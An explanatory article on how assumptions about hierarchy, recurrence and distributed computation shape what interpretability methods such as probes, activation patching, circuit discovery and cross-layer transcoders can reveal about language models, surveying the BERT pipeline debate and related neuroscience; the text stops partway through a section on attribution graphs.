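# How assumptions about hierarchy shape what AI interpretability methods can find

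## What are hierarchy, recurrence and heterarchy?

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts over many examples. Nobody writes down the rules the network ends up following, so researchers have to work them out after training. They usually do this by dividing the network into parts, finding what each part does, and tracing how one part affects another. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the long-standing agenda of the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic in similar terms, although the team has since moved much of its effort to nearer-term safety work.

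This way of working suits a system in which each function is carried out by its own part and the parts act in a fixed order. The worry is that the methods miss something when a computation is spread over many parts, runs in a loop, or has no fixed order of control among its parts. This worry contains three claims that each need their own evidence: that a method cannot represent such a computation, that it gives a wrong account of one, and that real models contain such computations. If real models don't contain them, the method's limitations do little harm.

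A small case shows how the form of a tool can limit what researchers find with it. Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and components called attention heads carry information from one token to another. Researchers often find a head that attends mostly to the token just before the current one and label it a "previous token head". In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues studied a four-layer model of 67 million weights that has such a head. They split the weights into simple pieces, using a method that lets one piece span several heads. Two of these pieces together produced the attention to recent tokens, and both had substantial weight in more than one head. Removing one of them sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended there strongly. Removing any other piece of the same type made no distinguishable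 difference.

An analysis that takes heads as its units would report one previous-token head and perhaps some heads that contribute less. It could not report a single mechanism that spans several heads, because it treats each head as a separate part. Whether the job is "distributed" also depends on the unit, since it is spread across several heads but sits in a single pair of weight components. For this reason, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the choice of unit, whether neuron, head or circuit, is itself a hypothesis that needs testing.

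### Inside a transformer

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A layer is a set of units that do this at the same stage. Most large language models use a design called the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a way that makes models easier to analyze part by part.

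A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector begins the residual stream, a running sum at each token position. The stream then passes through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a second layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Both kinds of layer take their input from the stream and add their result back to it:

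x → x + attention(x) → the new x + MLP(the new x)

After the last block, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token. One complete run through the model is called a forward pass.

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. For the token at position i, each head computes a weight A(i, j) for every position j that it may draw on. It then multiplies the vector from each of those positions by a matrix specific to that head and adds up the results, weighted by A. The weights determine which positions the information comes from, and the matrix determines what information moves. The pair of pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found is part of what computes A.

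Because the stream is a sum, a layer can use the original token vector and whatever any earlier layer added, without relying on the layers in between. The layers run in a fixed order, but they only loosely fit the usual picture of a hierarchy, in which each level works on the output of the level below. Elhage and colleagues also describe the heads within a layer as independent, which is exactly true of the algebra, since no head takes input from another head in the same layer. The previous-token result is compatible with this, because training can divide one job among parts that never exchange a signal.

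*Mechanist* (2026) catalogues 32 basic methods for analysing such models, in eleven families. Four kinds of tool come up most often in the argument over hierarchy:

- A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property, such as the tense of a sentence, from the network's internal activity.
- Ablation removes a component, or sets its output to zero or to an average, to see what changes.
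- Activation patching replaces a component's activity with its activity on a different input and measures the effect on the output.
- Attribution estimates how strongly each component influenced others on a given prompt, and an attribution graph draws those estimates as arrows.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, calls patching and ablation "the gold standard for localization". It recommends them for finding where a function is located, but leaves open whether a given function has a specific location.

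### Three distinctions that often merge

Distributed, recurrent and non-hierarchical are separate properties, though writers who doubt that networks are made of parts working in a fixed order tend to use the terms together. A function is localized if one identifiable part carries it out, and distributed if many parts contribute and none does it alone. A network is feedforward if signals travel in only one direction, and recurrent if some part's output later influences that same part. An arrangement is ranked if its parts have a single fixed order, and heterarchical if they have none, so that which part drives another can change, or two parts can drive each other.

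A toy circuit shows how localization, recurrence and ranking can vary one at a time. Suppose the circuit must keep an alarm sounding after a light flashes. The flash turns on a memory unit, which stays on by sending its output back to itself. The memory unit also drives an alarm unit, which sends nothing back. The memory is localized because a single unit holds it, the circuit is recurrent because that unit feeds itself, and the two units are ranked because influence runs only from the memory unit to the alarm unit.

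If a hundred units hold the memory, each with its own connection back to itself, and the alarm sounds when most of them are on, the memory is distributed, but the loops and the ranking remain. If the circuit instead has a single memory unit, and the alarm has a reset button that switches the memory off, either unit can override the other, depending on the occasion. The ranking is then no longer fixed, but the memory still sits in one unit and depends on a loop. If the original circuit loses only the memory unit's connection to itself, it becomes feedforward and the alarm sounds only while the light is on, but each unit keeps its one job and its rank.

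Evidence for one of these properties is therefore not evidence for the others. For example, showing that a function is spread over forty attention heads does not show that there is a loop, and a loop can still be orderly.

### McCulloch's circle of preferences

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch brought the term "heterarchy" into this discussion with *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* (1945). The paper treats each purposeful activity of an animal as a closed circuit that runs through the nervous system and the world and is directed at one goal. To choose between two incompatible acts, an animal needs a connection through which the circuit for one act inhibits the circuit for the other. If the circuits form a hierarchy, each inhibits all those below it. One goal then ranks first and one ranks last, and whenever A takes priority over B and B over C, A takes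 priority over C. McCulloch argued that asserting such an order means asserting that all values are amounts of one kind of thing.

Suppose instead that an animal prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No scale can reproduce these choices. If v gives the value of each option, the first two preferences require v(A) > v(B) > v(C), but the third requires v(C) > v(A). McCulloch wrote that experiments in aesthetics, economics and conditioned reflexes had produced circular preferences under constant conditions, though he named no study. He held that a single instance was enough to rule out a common scale.

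He then drew a net that would behave this way. It has six neurons in three circuits, joined by three inhibitory links. A's circuit inhibits B's, B's inhibits C's, and C's inhibits A's, so the links form a circle that cuts across all three circuits. A ranked net can be drawn on a flat page with no lines crossing, but this one needs either a crossing or a surface shaped like a ring doughnut. McCulloch concluded that an animal with such a net would be "unpredictable from any theory founded on a scale of values".

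Circular choices show that the options have no common scale, but they are weaker evidence for that particular wiring, because a single feedforward layer can make the same choices. Suppose three input units register which options are on offer. Output A fires when A is on offer and C is not, output B when B is on offer and A is not, and output C when C is on offer and B is not. Offered any two options, this layer picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and no signal returns to its source. Offered all three, it picks nothing. The options have no ranking even though the network's layers do. So heterarchy does not require recurrence, and behaviour alone does not show which kind of wiring produced it.

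Arbib, in *A Note on a Heterarchy of Values*, points out that McCulloch's meaning of "heterarchy" was not the dictionary one, rule by an alien. McCulloch's meaning still took hold in cybernetics, and by 1972 the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert were stressing heterarchical control in problem-solving programs. Some current uses are looser. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), which describes a brain-inspired AI system, applies the word to any flow of information that departs from a strict hierarchy, for instance through connections that skip levels. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025), in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, use it for the mixture of hierarchical and non-hierarchical connections in the neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Skipping levels is not enough for heterarchy in the stricter sense, since information constantly skips layers in a transformer and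 the layers still have an unambiguous order.

### What "hierarchy" can mean

"Hierarchy" also has several meanings. Hilgetag and Goulas (2020), in *‘Hierarchy’ in the organization of brain networks*, found at least four in neuroscience, sometimes within a single paper. The table lists them, and its right-hand column extends their scheme from brains to transformers.

| Sense | What fixes a part's level | Nearest counterpart in a transformer |
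|---|---|---|
| Sequence of connections | Fewest steps from the sensory input | Steps from the token vector |
| Gradient of features | Position along a gradual change, such as in the density of neurons | Any property that changes steadily with depth |
| Progression of scales | Which units contain which smaller units | Heads within layers, layers within the model |
| Sorting of connection patterns | The cell layers of the cortex in which connections between two areas begin and end | None |

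Different senses of hierarchy can give different results for the same system. Hilgetag and Goulas report that when areas of the monkey visual system are ranked by steps from the retina, those that begin responding at nearly the same time sit at the same level, with one exception. The same areas sit at different levels in the well-known diagram that sorts areas by connection pattern. In a transformer, every layer is one step from the input by the shortest route, since every layer can draw on the original token vector. Only the longest route gives the familiar layer numbering. Hilgetag and Goulas also mention a possible fifth sense, hierarchy as control or dominance, which is the sense McCulloch was attacking.

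The philosophers Burnston and Haueis, in *Evolving Concepts of “Hierarchy” in Systems Neuroscience*, reduce the various concepts of hierarchy to two approaches. In a representational hierarchy, higher parts represent more abstract things, so the lowest parts represent edges, and higher ones represent shapes and then categories such as faces. In a topological hierarchy, a part ranks high if it is central to the network, for example because it has many connections or because many of the shortest paths between other parts run through it. A part can be central whatever it represents. Their best example is V4, an area of the visual cortex. The representational approach places it at level 5 of 10, with responsibility for colour and complex shape, but on measures of centrality it ranks near the top of the whole brain network.

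Burnston and Haueis leave open whether the topological ranking supports the representational one, replaces it, or describes a different aspect of the same brain. The contrast is useful for language models because a head in an early layer would be low in the order of computation but high in influence if dozens of later components used its output. Whether that head is "low in the hierarchy" would then depend on which sense of hierarchy is meant.

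### Unrolling a loop

Recurrence has an exact definition, but there is a standard way to redraw it so that it seems to disappear. Take a part that computes a new state from its last state and a fixed input x:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x)

Applying f three times, starting from h(0), gives h(1) = f(h(0), x), h(2) = f(h(1), x) and h(3) = f(h(2), x). Unrolling turns these three steps into the three layers of a feedforward network, each applying f with the same weights and passing its result to the next. This network computes exactly the same thing as the three recurrent steps.

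An old method for finding square roots is an example of recurrence. Let f(h, x) = (h + x/h)/2, with x = 2 and h(0) = 1. The next three states are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142, the last of which is the square root of 2 to four decimal places. The unrolled diagram includes all of these values but doesn't show that its three boxes are the same part used three times.

Because of that omission, an analyst who had only the diagram might describe three mechanisms where there is one. One can delete the second box in the diagram and keep the other two, but deleting the part in the machine removes all three steps, and editing its weights changes all three. The diagram also has no box for a fourth step, which the machine could take at any time. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) describes a vision model that runs its loop until it reaches a set level of confidence, so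 easy images take fewer steps than hard ones. A diagram with a fixed number of boxes, all used every time, can't describe that model on every image.

*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) concludes that no task strictly requires recurrence, because any loop that runs for a finite time can be unrolled into a feedforward network. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte accept this equivalence but stress that a feedforward network is a recurrent network without the return connections, and that the unrolled version of a real loop may be too large for any brain or device to hold. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because van Bergen and Kriegeskorte's point is about the machinery that computes a function, not which functions a network can compute. The 2023 paper also grants that the implementations differ in important ways. Interpretability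 research aims to describe the machinery, and the equivalence does not settle how to do that. Hu and colleagues suggest that the right description of a recurrent computation may be a trajectory, the path its state follows over time, rather than a chain of components.

In language models, recurrence or something close to it can arise in three places. Some models are designed to run the same block of layers several times before giving an output, so the square-root example describes them almost literally.

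An ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer, so no part receives its own output within a forward pass. Training might still give neighbouring layers similar jobs, with each refining the previous layer's result. Such a model would be feedforward by definition but would behave like an unrolled loop whose copies differ slightly. There is a precedent in residual networks, vision models whose layers also add to a running sum. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte recount that these become formally equivalent to recurrent networks when certain layers share weights, and that versions trained under that constraint performed about as well as unconstrained ones. Repeated steps can therefore work in such networks, but this is not evidence that an unconstrained language model learns them.

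The remaining loop runs outside the layers. Each token a language model produces becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, and this is the only way the output of higher layers can influence lower ones. Within a single pass, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones.

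## Does finding information in a layer show that it is processed there?

The belief that language models process text in stages rests largely on probes. Researchers train a separate probe for the same property at every layer and compare their accuracy. Many have concluded that the model processes the property in the layers where accuracy peaks.

### How a probe works

Suppose the property is tense. A researcher runs a few thousand sentences through a model, whose weights stay fixed, and records the vector at each verb in layer 5. Each verb already has a label, past or present. The researcher then looks for weights that turn the vectors into the labels. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, use a formula that gives the best weights in one step:

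W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

X holds the recorded vectors, one per row, and Y holds the labels. I is the identity matrix, and the constant λ keeps the weights small. The probe's score is its accuracy on words that weren't used to fit it. The researcher then fits and scores a new probe for each of the remaining layers.

This probe is linear, meaning it only multiplies and adds. A small neural network used as the probe can detect non-linear codes that a linear probe misses, but it can also learn more of the task by itself.

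If the score for parts of speech levels off at layer 3 and the score for what pronouns refer to levels off at layer 16, this does not show that the model works out grammar first and reference later. A layer receives the sentence only through the output of earlier layers, so it cannot add information about the sentence, and a rising score means only that a property has become easier to read. The residual stream is also a running sum, so a property that layer 3 makes readable will usually stay readable at layer 20 unless something overwrites it, and the score at layer 20 can be high even if that layer does nothing with the property.

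### The BERT pipeline

The best-known claim of this kind concerns BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT processes a whole sentence at once and learned by filling in masked (blanked-out) words. Older language-processing programs often worked as pipelines in which one module tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the grammar, and later ones worked out who did what to whom and which phrases referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether BERT's layers followed the same order in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*.

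They probed the 24-layer version of BERT on eight labelling tasks. Since information about a word might be spread over several layers, each probe could read a weighted mixture of all layers up to a given one. If S(ℓ) is the score of the probe that reads up to layer ℓ, the gain from that layer is Δ(ℓ) = S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1). They summarised each task by its "expected layer":

expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

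Both sums run from layer 1 to the last layer. The expected layer rose across tasks in roughly the order of the classical pipeline: parts of speech, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing). Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT represents the steps of the pipeline in a localizable way.

Tenney and colleagues were more careful than many later citations suggest. They called the work exploratory and warned that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it. They also found that the order of linguistic levels across layers held only on average. In a sentence beginning "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", probes on early layers labelled Toronto as a place. Probes on later layers labelled it as an organisation, the sports team, after the semantic-role probe had identified Toronto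 as the thing being smoked. Tenney and colleagues took this as a high-level decision revising a lower-level one, but the timing alone does not show that one caused the other, and they chose to examine ambiguous sentences. Still, although BERT's layers always run in the same sequence, a later layer can change a label that linguists would call low-level, so linguistic levels need not follow the order of the layers.

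### What an average layer hides

The expected layer is an average, so very different patterns can produce the same value. If a probe gains 10 points at layer 1 and 10 at layer 11, its expected layer is (1×10 + 11×10)/20 = 6, even though the probe gains nothing at layer 6. A single gain of 20 points at layer 6 gives the same result.

Adding a layer to a probe's input can also lower its score, because the extra input can cause errors. If the score rises by 10 points at layer 2 and falls by 2 at layer 12, the average layer, weighted by these changes, is (2×10 − 12×2)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, which does not correspond to any layer in the model.

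The choice of test sentences matters too. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the original ordering on the 12-layer BERT but disputed what it meant. For several tasks, they found that the expected layer rose with the distance between the words relevant to the answer. Within any given range of distances, grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities (people, places and organisations), but the order reversed when the dependency examples had long distances and the named-entity examples had short ones. By varying the mix of distances, they could obtain 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven tasks, so the tasks constrain the order without fully determining it.

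In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined both this work and a 2019 study by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, which had placed surface information, such as sentence length, at the bottom of BERT, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Niu and colleagues pointed out that the 2019 study's three syntactic tasks and four of its five semantic tasks all peaked between layers 6 and 9. For tense, the largest difference between layer 6 and layer 11 was 0.3 percentage points.

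They found a similar problem with the expected layers. These correlated very strongly with the classical order (r = 0.93), but so did how evenly each task's gains were spread over the layers. Every task had its largest gain in the first four layers, and six of the eight had it in the very first. The gains on supposedly late tasks tailed off more slowly rather than peaking later. Gains spread perfectly evenly over 24 layers have an expected layer of 12.5, so a task can seem to belong to deeper layers just because its gains are spread out. The 2019 paper's other measure, based on how heavily the probes weighted each layer, correlated only weakly with the classical order (r = 0.32).

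Niu and colleagues then built their own probe, GridLoc, which learns how much weight to put on each token and layer for each sentence. They ran it on ten tasks with 20 random starting points and recorded 30 rounds of training for each run. The rank correlation between a task's top layer and its place in the pipeline was 0.50 across all ten tasks, but only 0.13 without the surface tasks. The layers given the most weight changed with the sentence and the random start, while the tokens given the most weight were much more stable. A probe for tense, for instance, put its weight on the verb. In a task about the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, the probe used prepositions at around layer 3 and nouns at around layer 7, although both belong to the same level of the classical pipeline.

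GridLoc relies on the disputed assumption that the weights it learns indicate importance. Its result weakens the case for a pipeline more than it establishes a different structure. Niu and colleagues judged the evidence equally consistent with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) had found a rough pipeline in both a Dutch model and a multilingual one, but with part-of-speech information more spread out across the layers than its peak suggested.

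### Later models

Work on newer models supports a weaker version of the claim, in which some properties become readable earlier than others but are not replaced by them. Li and Subramani probed 25 models, most newer than BERT and the largest with 8 billion weights. In English, a linear probe could read inflection, such as tense or plural, with 90 to 100% accuracy at nearly every depth. The underlying word (*walk* for *walked*) became harder to read with depth.

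In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) measured how similarly DeepSeek-V3 represents two kinds of matched sentences. One kind had the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, and the other kind were paraphrases. Their similarity score runs from 0 for unrelated sets of vectors to 1 for sets with matching nearest neighbours. Sentences with matching parts of speech scored above 0.7 at every layer when the measure kept word order. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and their scores dropped clearly only at the very end.

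Acevedo and colleagues regard this as partial confirmation of the pipeline. Meaning becomes prominent later than syntax, but syntax remains prominent alongside it, which would not happen in a pipeline of separate stages. They did not test whether the model uses either signal when it generates text.

The layers where a property is readable can also depend on the model. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) compared where the difference between idiomatic and conventional sentences appears in two models of about a billion weights each. The difference was weak in the early layers of Llama 3.2 and clear from the middle layers on, while in Gemma 3 it was clearest at the input and in the early layers, then faded. If the distinction is readable before attention has combined the words, the probe may be detecting vocabulary rather than an interpretation of the sentence.

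The strongest recent evidence for early syntax and late meaning comes from a paper co-written by Penn, a critic of the pipeline who also co-wrote the 2022 re-examination. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026) uses a method that needs no probe. It looks for tokens whose direction predicts the length of the other tokens' vectors. In the early layers of five models, the tokens whose neighbours in direction had short vectors were mostly function words, such as *the* and *of*.

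They then tested BERT by setting such tokens to zero. At layer 1, this cut part-of-speech tagging from 91.5% to 6.8%, compared with 74.0% when they zeroed the same number of random tokens. Sentiment classification fell from 94.9% to 61.1%, compared with 77.9% for random tokens and about 50% for guessing between positive and negative. At layer 12, zeroing the tokens whose neighbours had long vectors cut sentiment classification to 69.6% but left tagging at 90.2%. Early damage therefore hurt both tasks, while late damage mostly hurt sentiment classification. A pipeline would produce this pattern, but it could also arise because early damage has more layers to spread through. Liu and colleagues ran these removals only on BERT, so they have not tested the causal part of the argument on newer models.

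### Readable or used?

A high probe score has at least three explanations. The model may use the property, it may carry the property without using it, or the probe may have learned the task from its own training examples.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for the last of these. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that *dog* might always count as a verb. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as the score on real tags minus the score on random ones. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model older than BERT, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its high score on real tags was much weaker evidence about ELMo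 than the linear probe's.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe predicted real part-of-speech tags slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which helps a probe whether or not the layer represents parts of speech.

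For the same reason, low selectivity is not always the probe's fault. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone, because a layer that makes words easy to identify also makes random tags easy to learn. Li and Subramani's probes for word identity, for example, had near-zero selectivity, but the control task also depended on recognising each word form, so the real and control tasks needed much the same information.

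Control tasks work best when they preserve the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether activation patching with a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes still outperformed it.

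Even a perfectly selective probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer. A probe still identified tense from one network trained on this data with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

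Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. Without these vectors, accuracy fell to about 63% for both networks, still above chance. In an artificial task where only the first letter of a string mattered, networks also retained information about a letter that Ravichander and colleagues had inserted at random. Smaller networks retained less of it. These were small networks of an older type than the transformer, but the results show that a network can retain information that its task does not require.

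In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it and checking how BERT's predictions changed. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what remained, and continued until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Repetition matters because a property may survive the loss of one direction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) likewise holds that removing a single direction does not test whether a property is necessary. For comparison, Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions.

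The table gives their results for BERT's last layer with no words masked, in percent. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
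| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing a property damaged the model's performance. A probe could identify the start of a phrase well, yet removing that information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did a great deal of harm. The result for syntactic dependencies is hard to interpret, because the method removed 738 directions and removing as many at random did almost as much damage.

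Elazar and colleagues also repeated the removal layer by layer. With the target words masked, as in BERT's training, removing part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes read it accurately only towards the final layers. Removing phrase boundaries did the most damage in the middle layers. With the words visible, probes read part of speech well at every layer, but removing it did the most damage at layer 11, whereas in the pipeline account parts of speech are processed early. A property can therefore be important at one layer and remain readable at another.

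The method removes only information that a linear probe can find. It can also remove information correlated with the target, and later layers sometimes rebuild what it deleted. Its results are better evidence than a probe score that the model uses the information, but they do not show exactly where a function is performed.

### The same dispute about brains

Neuroscientists argued over similar evidence before language models existed. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues used brain scans to identify an area on the underside of the temporal lobe that responded more strongly to faces than to other objects, and proposed that it was specialised for perceiving faces. In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues reported that faces, houses and other categories each produced a distinct pattern of activity across a wide stretch of the temporal lobe's underside. They could tell the categories apart from these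 patterns even when they excluded the areas that responded most strongly to each category.

Haxby's result shows that information about faces is available outside the face area, but not that the rest of the brain uses the information found there, because the researchers extracted it with their own analysis. Similarly, a strong response to faces in one area does not show that the rest of the brain uses that response. Hu and colleagues note that later work with lesions, drugs and electrical stimulation established that face-selective neurons contribute to face perception, but not what those neurons compute or how they work with other regions.

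Hu and colleagues also cite two studies that separate the issues more clearly. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) found that the activity of many neurons in the prefrontal cortex still carried the variables of a task without relying on neurons individually selective for them. A search for selective cells would have missed that information, so looking at single units can understate how widely information is spread. Grootswagers and colleagues (2018) found that the category of an image could be decoded across much of the human visual system, but that only some of the decodable patterns predicted how people categorised it. Decoding can therefore overstate how widely the brain uses information.

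### What a probe can establish

Probes are still a sound way to study the narrower question of what information can be recovered from a layer. Ravichander and colleagues defend this use because, if another system will take a network's vectors as input, what those vectors contain matters regardless of how it got there. Likewise, an engineer who wants to detect a property from a model's activity needs the property to be readable, whether or not the model uses it.

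If a linear probe can't recover a property at some layer, a later component that reads that layer linearly can't recover it either, though a non-linear one might. When the same kind of probe fails at layer 3 and succeeds at layer 10, a computation between them has changed the form of the information. This is evidence of order in the model's processing, but it doesn't identify the component that made the change or show that the model needed it.

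## What can a circuit diagram leave out?

Researchers use circuit analysis to look for the components that a probe cannot identify. They pick one behaviour, search for the components and connections that produce it, and draw a diagram with boxes for the components and arrows for influence. The arrows run only from input to output, and the researchers decide what counts as a box before they search. Both conventions affect what the diagram can show.

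### How researchers find a circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual procedure for finding a circuit into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that produce it, and a metric for how well the model does. They then divide the model into parts and draw them as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of arrows in which no path returns to its starting point. Finally, they use activation patching to remove as many parts and connections as they can without losing the behaviour.

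For example, GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Researchers pair this prompt with one whose first year ends in 01, so that almost any completion would make sense. They run the model on the second prompt and save the activity of every component. Then they run it on the first prompt but replace one component's activity with the saved version. If the model becomes less likely to choose a number above 17, that component was carrying information about the 17.

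The second step, choosing the parts, comes before any measurement. A researcher can draw one box for each attention head and each MLP, one for each neuron (a single unit inside an MLP), or a separate box for the same head at every token position. Patching then ranks only the boxes the researcher chose, so patching heads could not have singled out the mechanism that Bushnaq and colleagues found.

### The indirect-object circuit

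In the standard historical example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. They measured the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

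GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's activity only along chosen routes. This let them separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads. They took the replacement activity from sentences with three unrelated names.

At the final position, they found "name mover" heads that attend to Mary and copy her name to the output. Earlier "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) keep the name movers from attending to John, and they depend on heads that detect that John appears twice. The signal from the S-inhibition heads carries more about the position of the first "John" than about the name itself. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

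To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average activity. The score difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. They also required the circuit and the full model to respond alike when both lost the same heads. The circuit passed this test when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that made the two differ by as much as 3.09, almost all of the original score. Part of the difficulty was that other heads took over when the name movers were removed, which the next section discusses.

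A smaller circuit, without the heads that take over or the heads that push against the right answer, matched the model's normal output at least as well as the larger one. Comparing outputs therefore could not show which diagram was more complete.

The diagram also leaves out the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues kept running but did not study closely. Removing any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. Testing one component at a time would have made each of these MLPs look nearly irrelevant, although the model needed some of them.

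The choice of metric also limits what a circuit diagram shows. Comparing two names ignores every other word the model might produce, and the average probability of the correct name was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to the task partly because the model sometimes fails at it, and counted the model as correct on 79.7% of its prompts.

### Automating the search

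Conmy and colleagues automated the third step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts with the whole graph and works from the output back to the input. At each component, it tries deleting every incoming arrow in turn, by substituting activity from the second prompt. Let G be the full model, H the graph that remains so far, and D a measure of how far apart their predictions are (the KL divergence). ACDC deletes an arrow for good if

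D(G, H without the arrow) − D(G, H) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. On the task with the years, Conmy and colleagues reduced about 32,000 arrows to 68, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

The algorithm tended to miss the heads that push against the right answer in the indirect-object task. It never recovered them when the metric was the difference between the two names' scores, because deleting a component that lowers that difference looks like an improvement. Its results also depended on what replaced a deleted component's activity. On two toy transformers built to run known programs, it did poorly with activity from other prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

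A search that deletes one arrow at a time can also miss redundant routes. Suppose two arrows carry the same signal and either is enough. The search removes the first because deleting it has no effect, then keeps the second because it is now essential. The finished diagram shows only one of the model's two routes, and the order of the search determines which one. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order changed their results, though they do not attribute it to redundancy.

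### From heads to features

A head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers prefer to build circuits from features, the items in a learned dictionary. A sparse autoencoder can rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features, but it doesn't show how the next layer uses them. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a long list of mostly inactive features in between. Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace connections between features.

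*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion weights and found that the transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and readable as sparse autoencoders. The resulting circuits separate into a part that is the same for every input and a part that depends on the input.

When each layer has its own transcoder, the same feature tends to appear repeatedly. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that a feature can become active at one layer and keep influencing later ones, so each later transcoder learns its own version of it.

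Crosscoders avoid this by using one dictionary for several layers, so a feature that persists through six layers needs one entry instead of six. In its most general form, a crosscoder reads all of those layers together, which leaves open where the feature began. A cross-layer transcoder restores a direction. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

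features(ℓ) = f(E(ℓ) · stream(ℓ))

predicted MLP output(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · features(1) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · features(ℓ)

E and D are learned matrices, and f sets weak activity to zero. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises active features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

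### How an attribution graph works

Ameisen and colleagues used these features to draw attribution graphs, each of which describes how the model chose one token on one prompt. The boxes are active features, the tokens of the prompt, the possible outputs, and errors. The weight of an arrow from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = activity of s × linear effect of s on t

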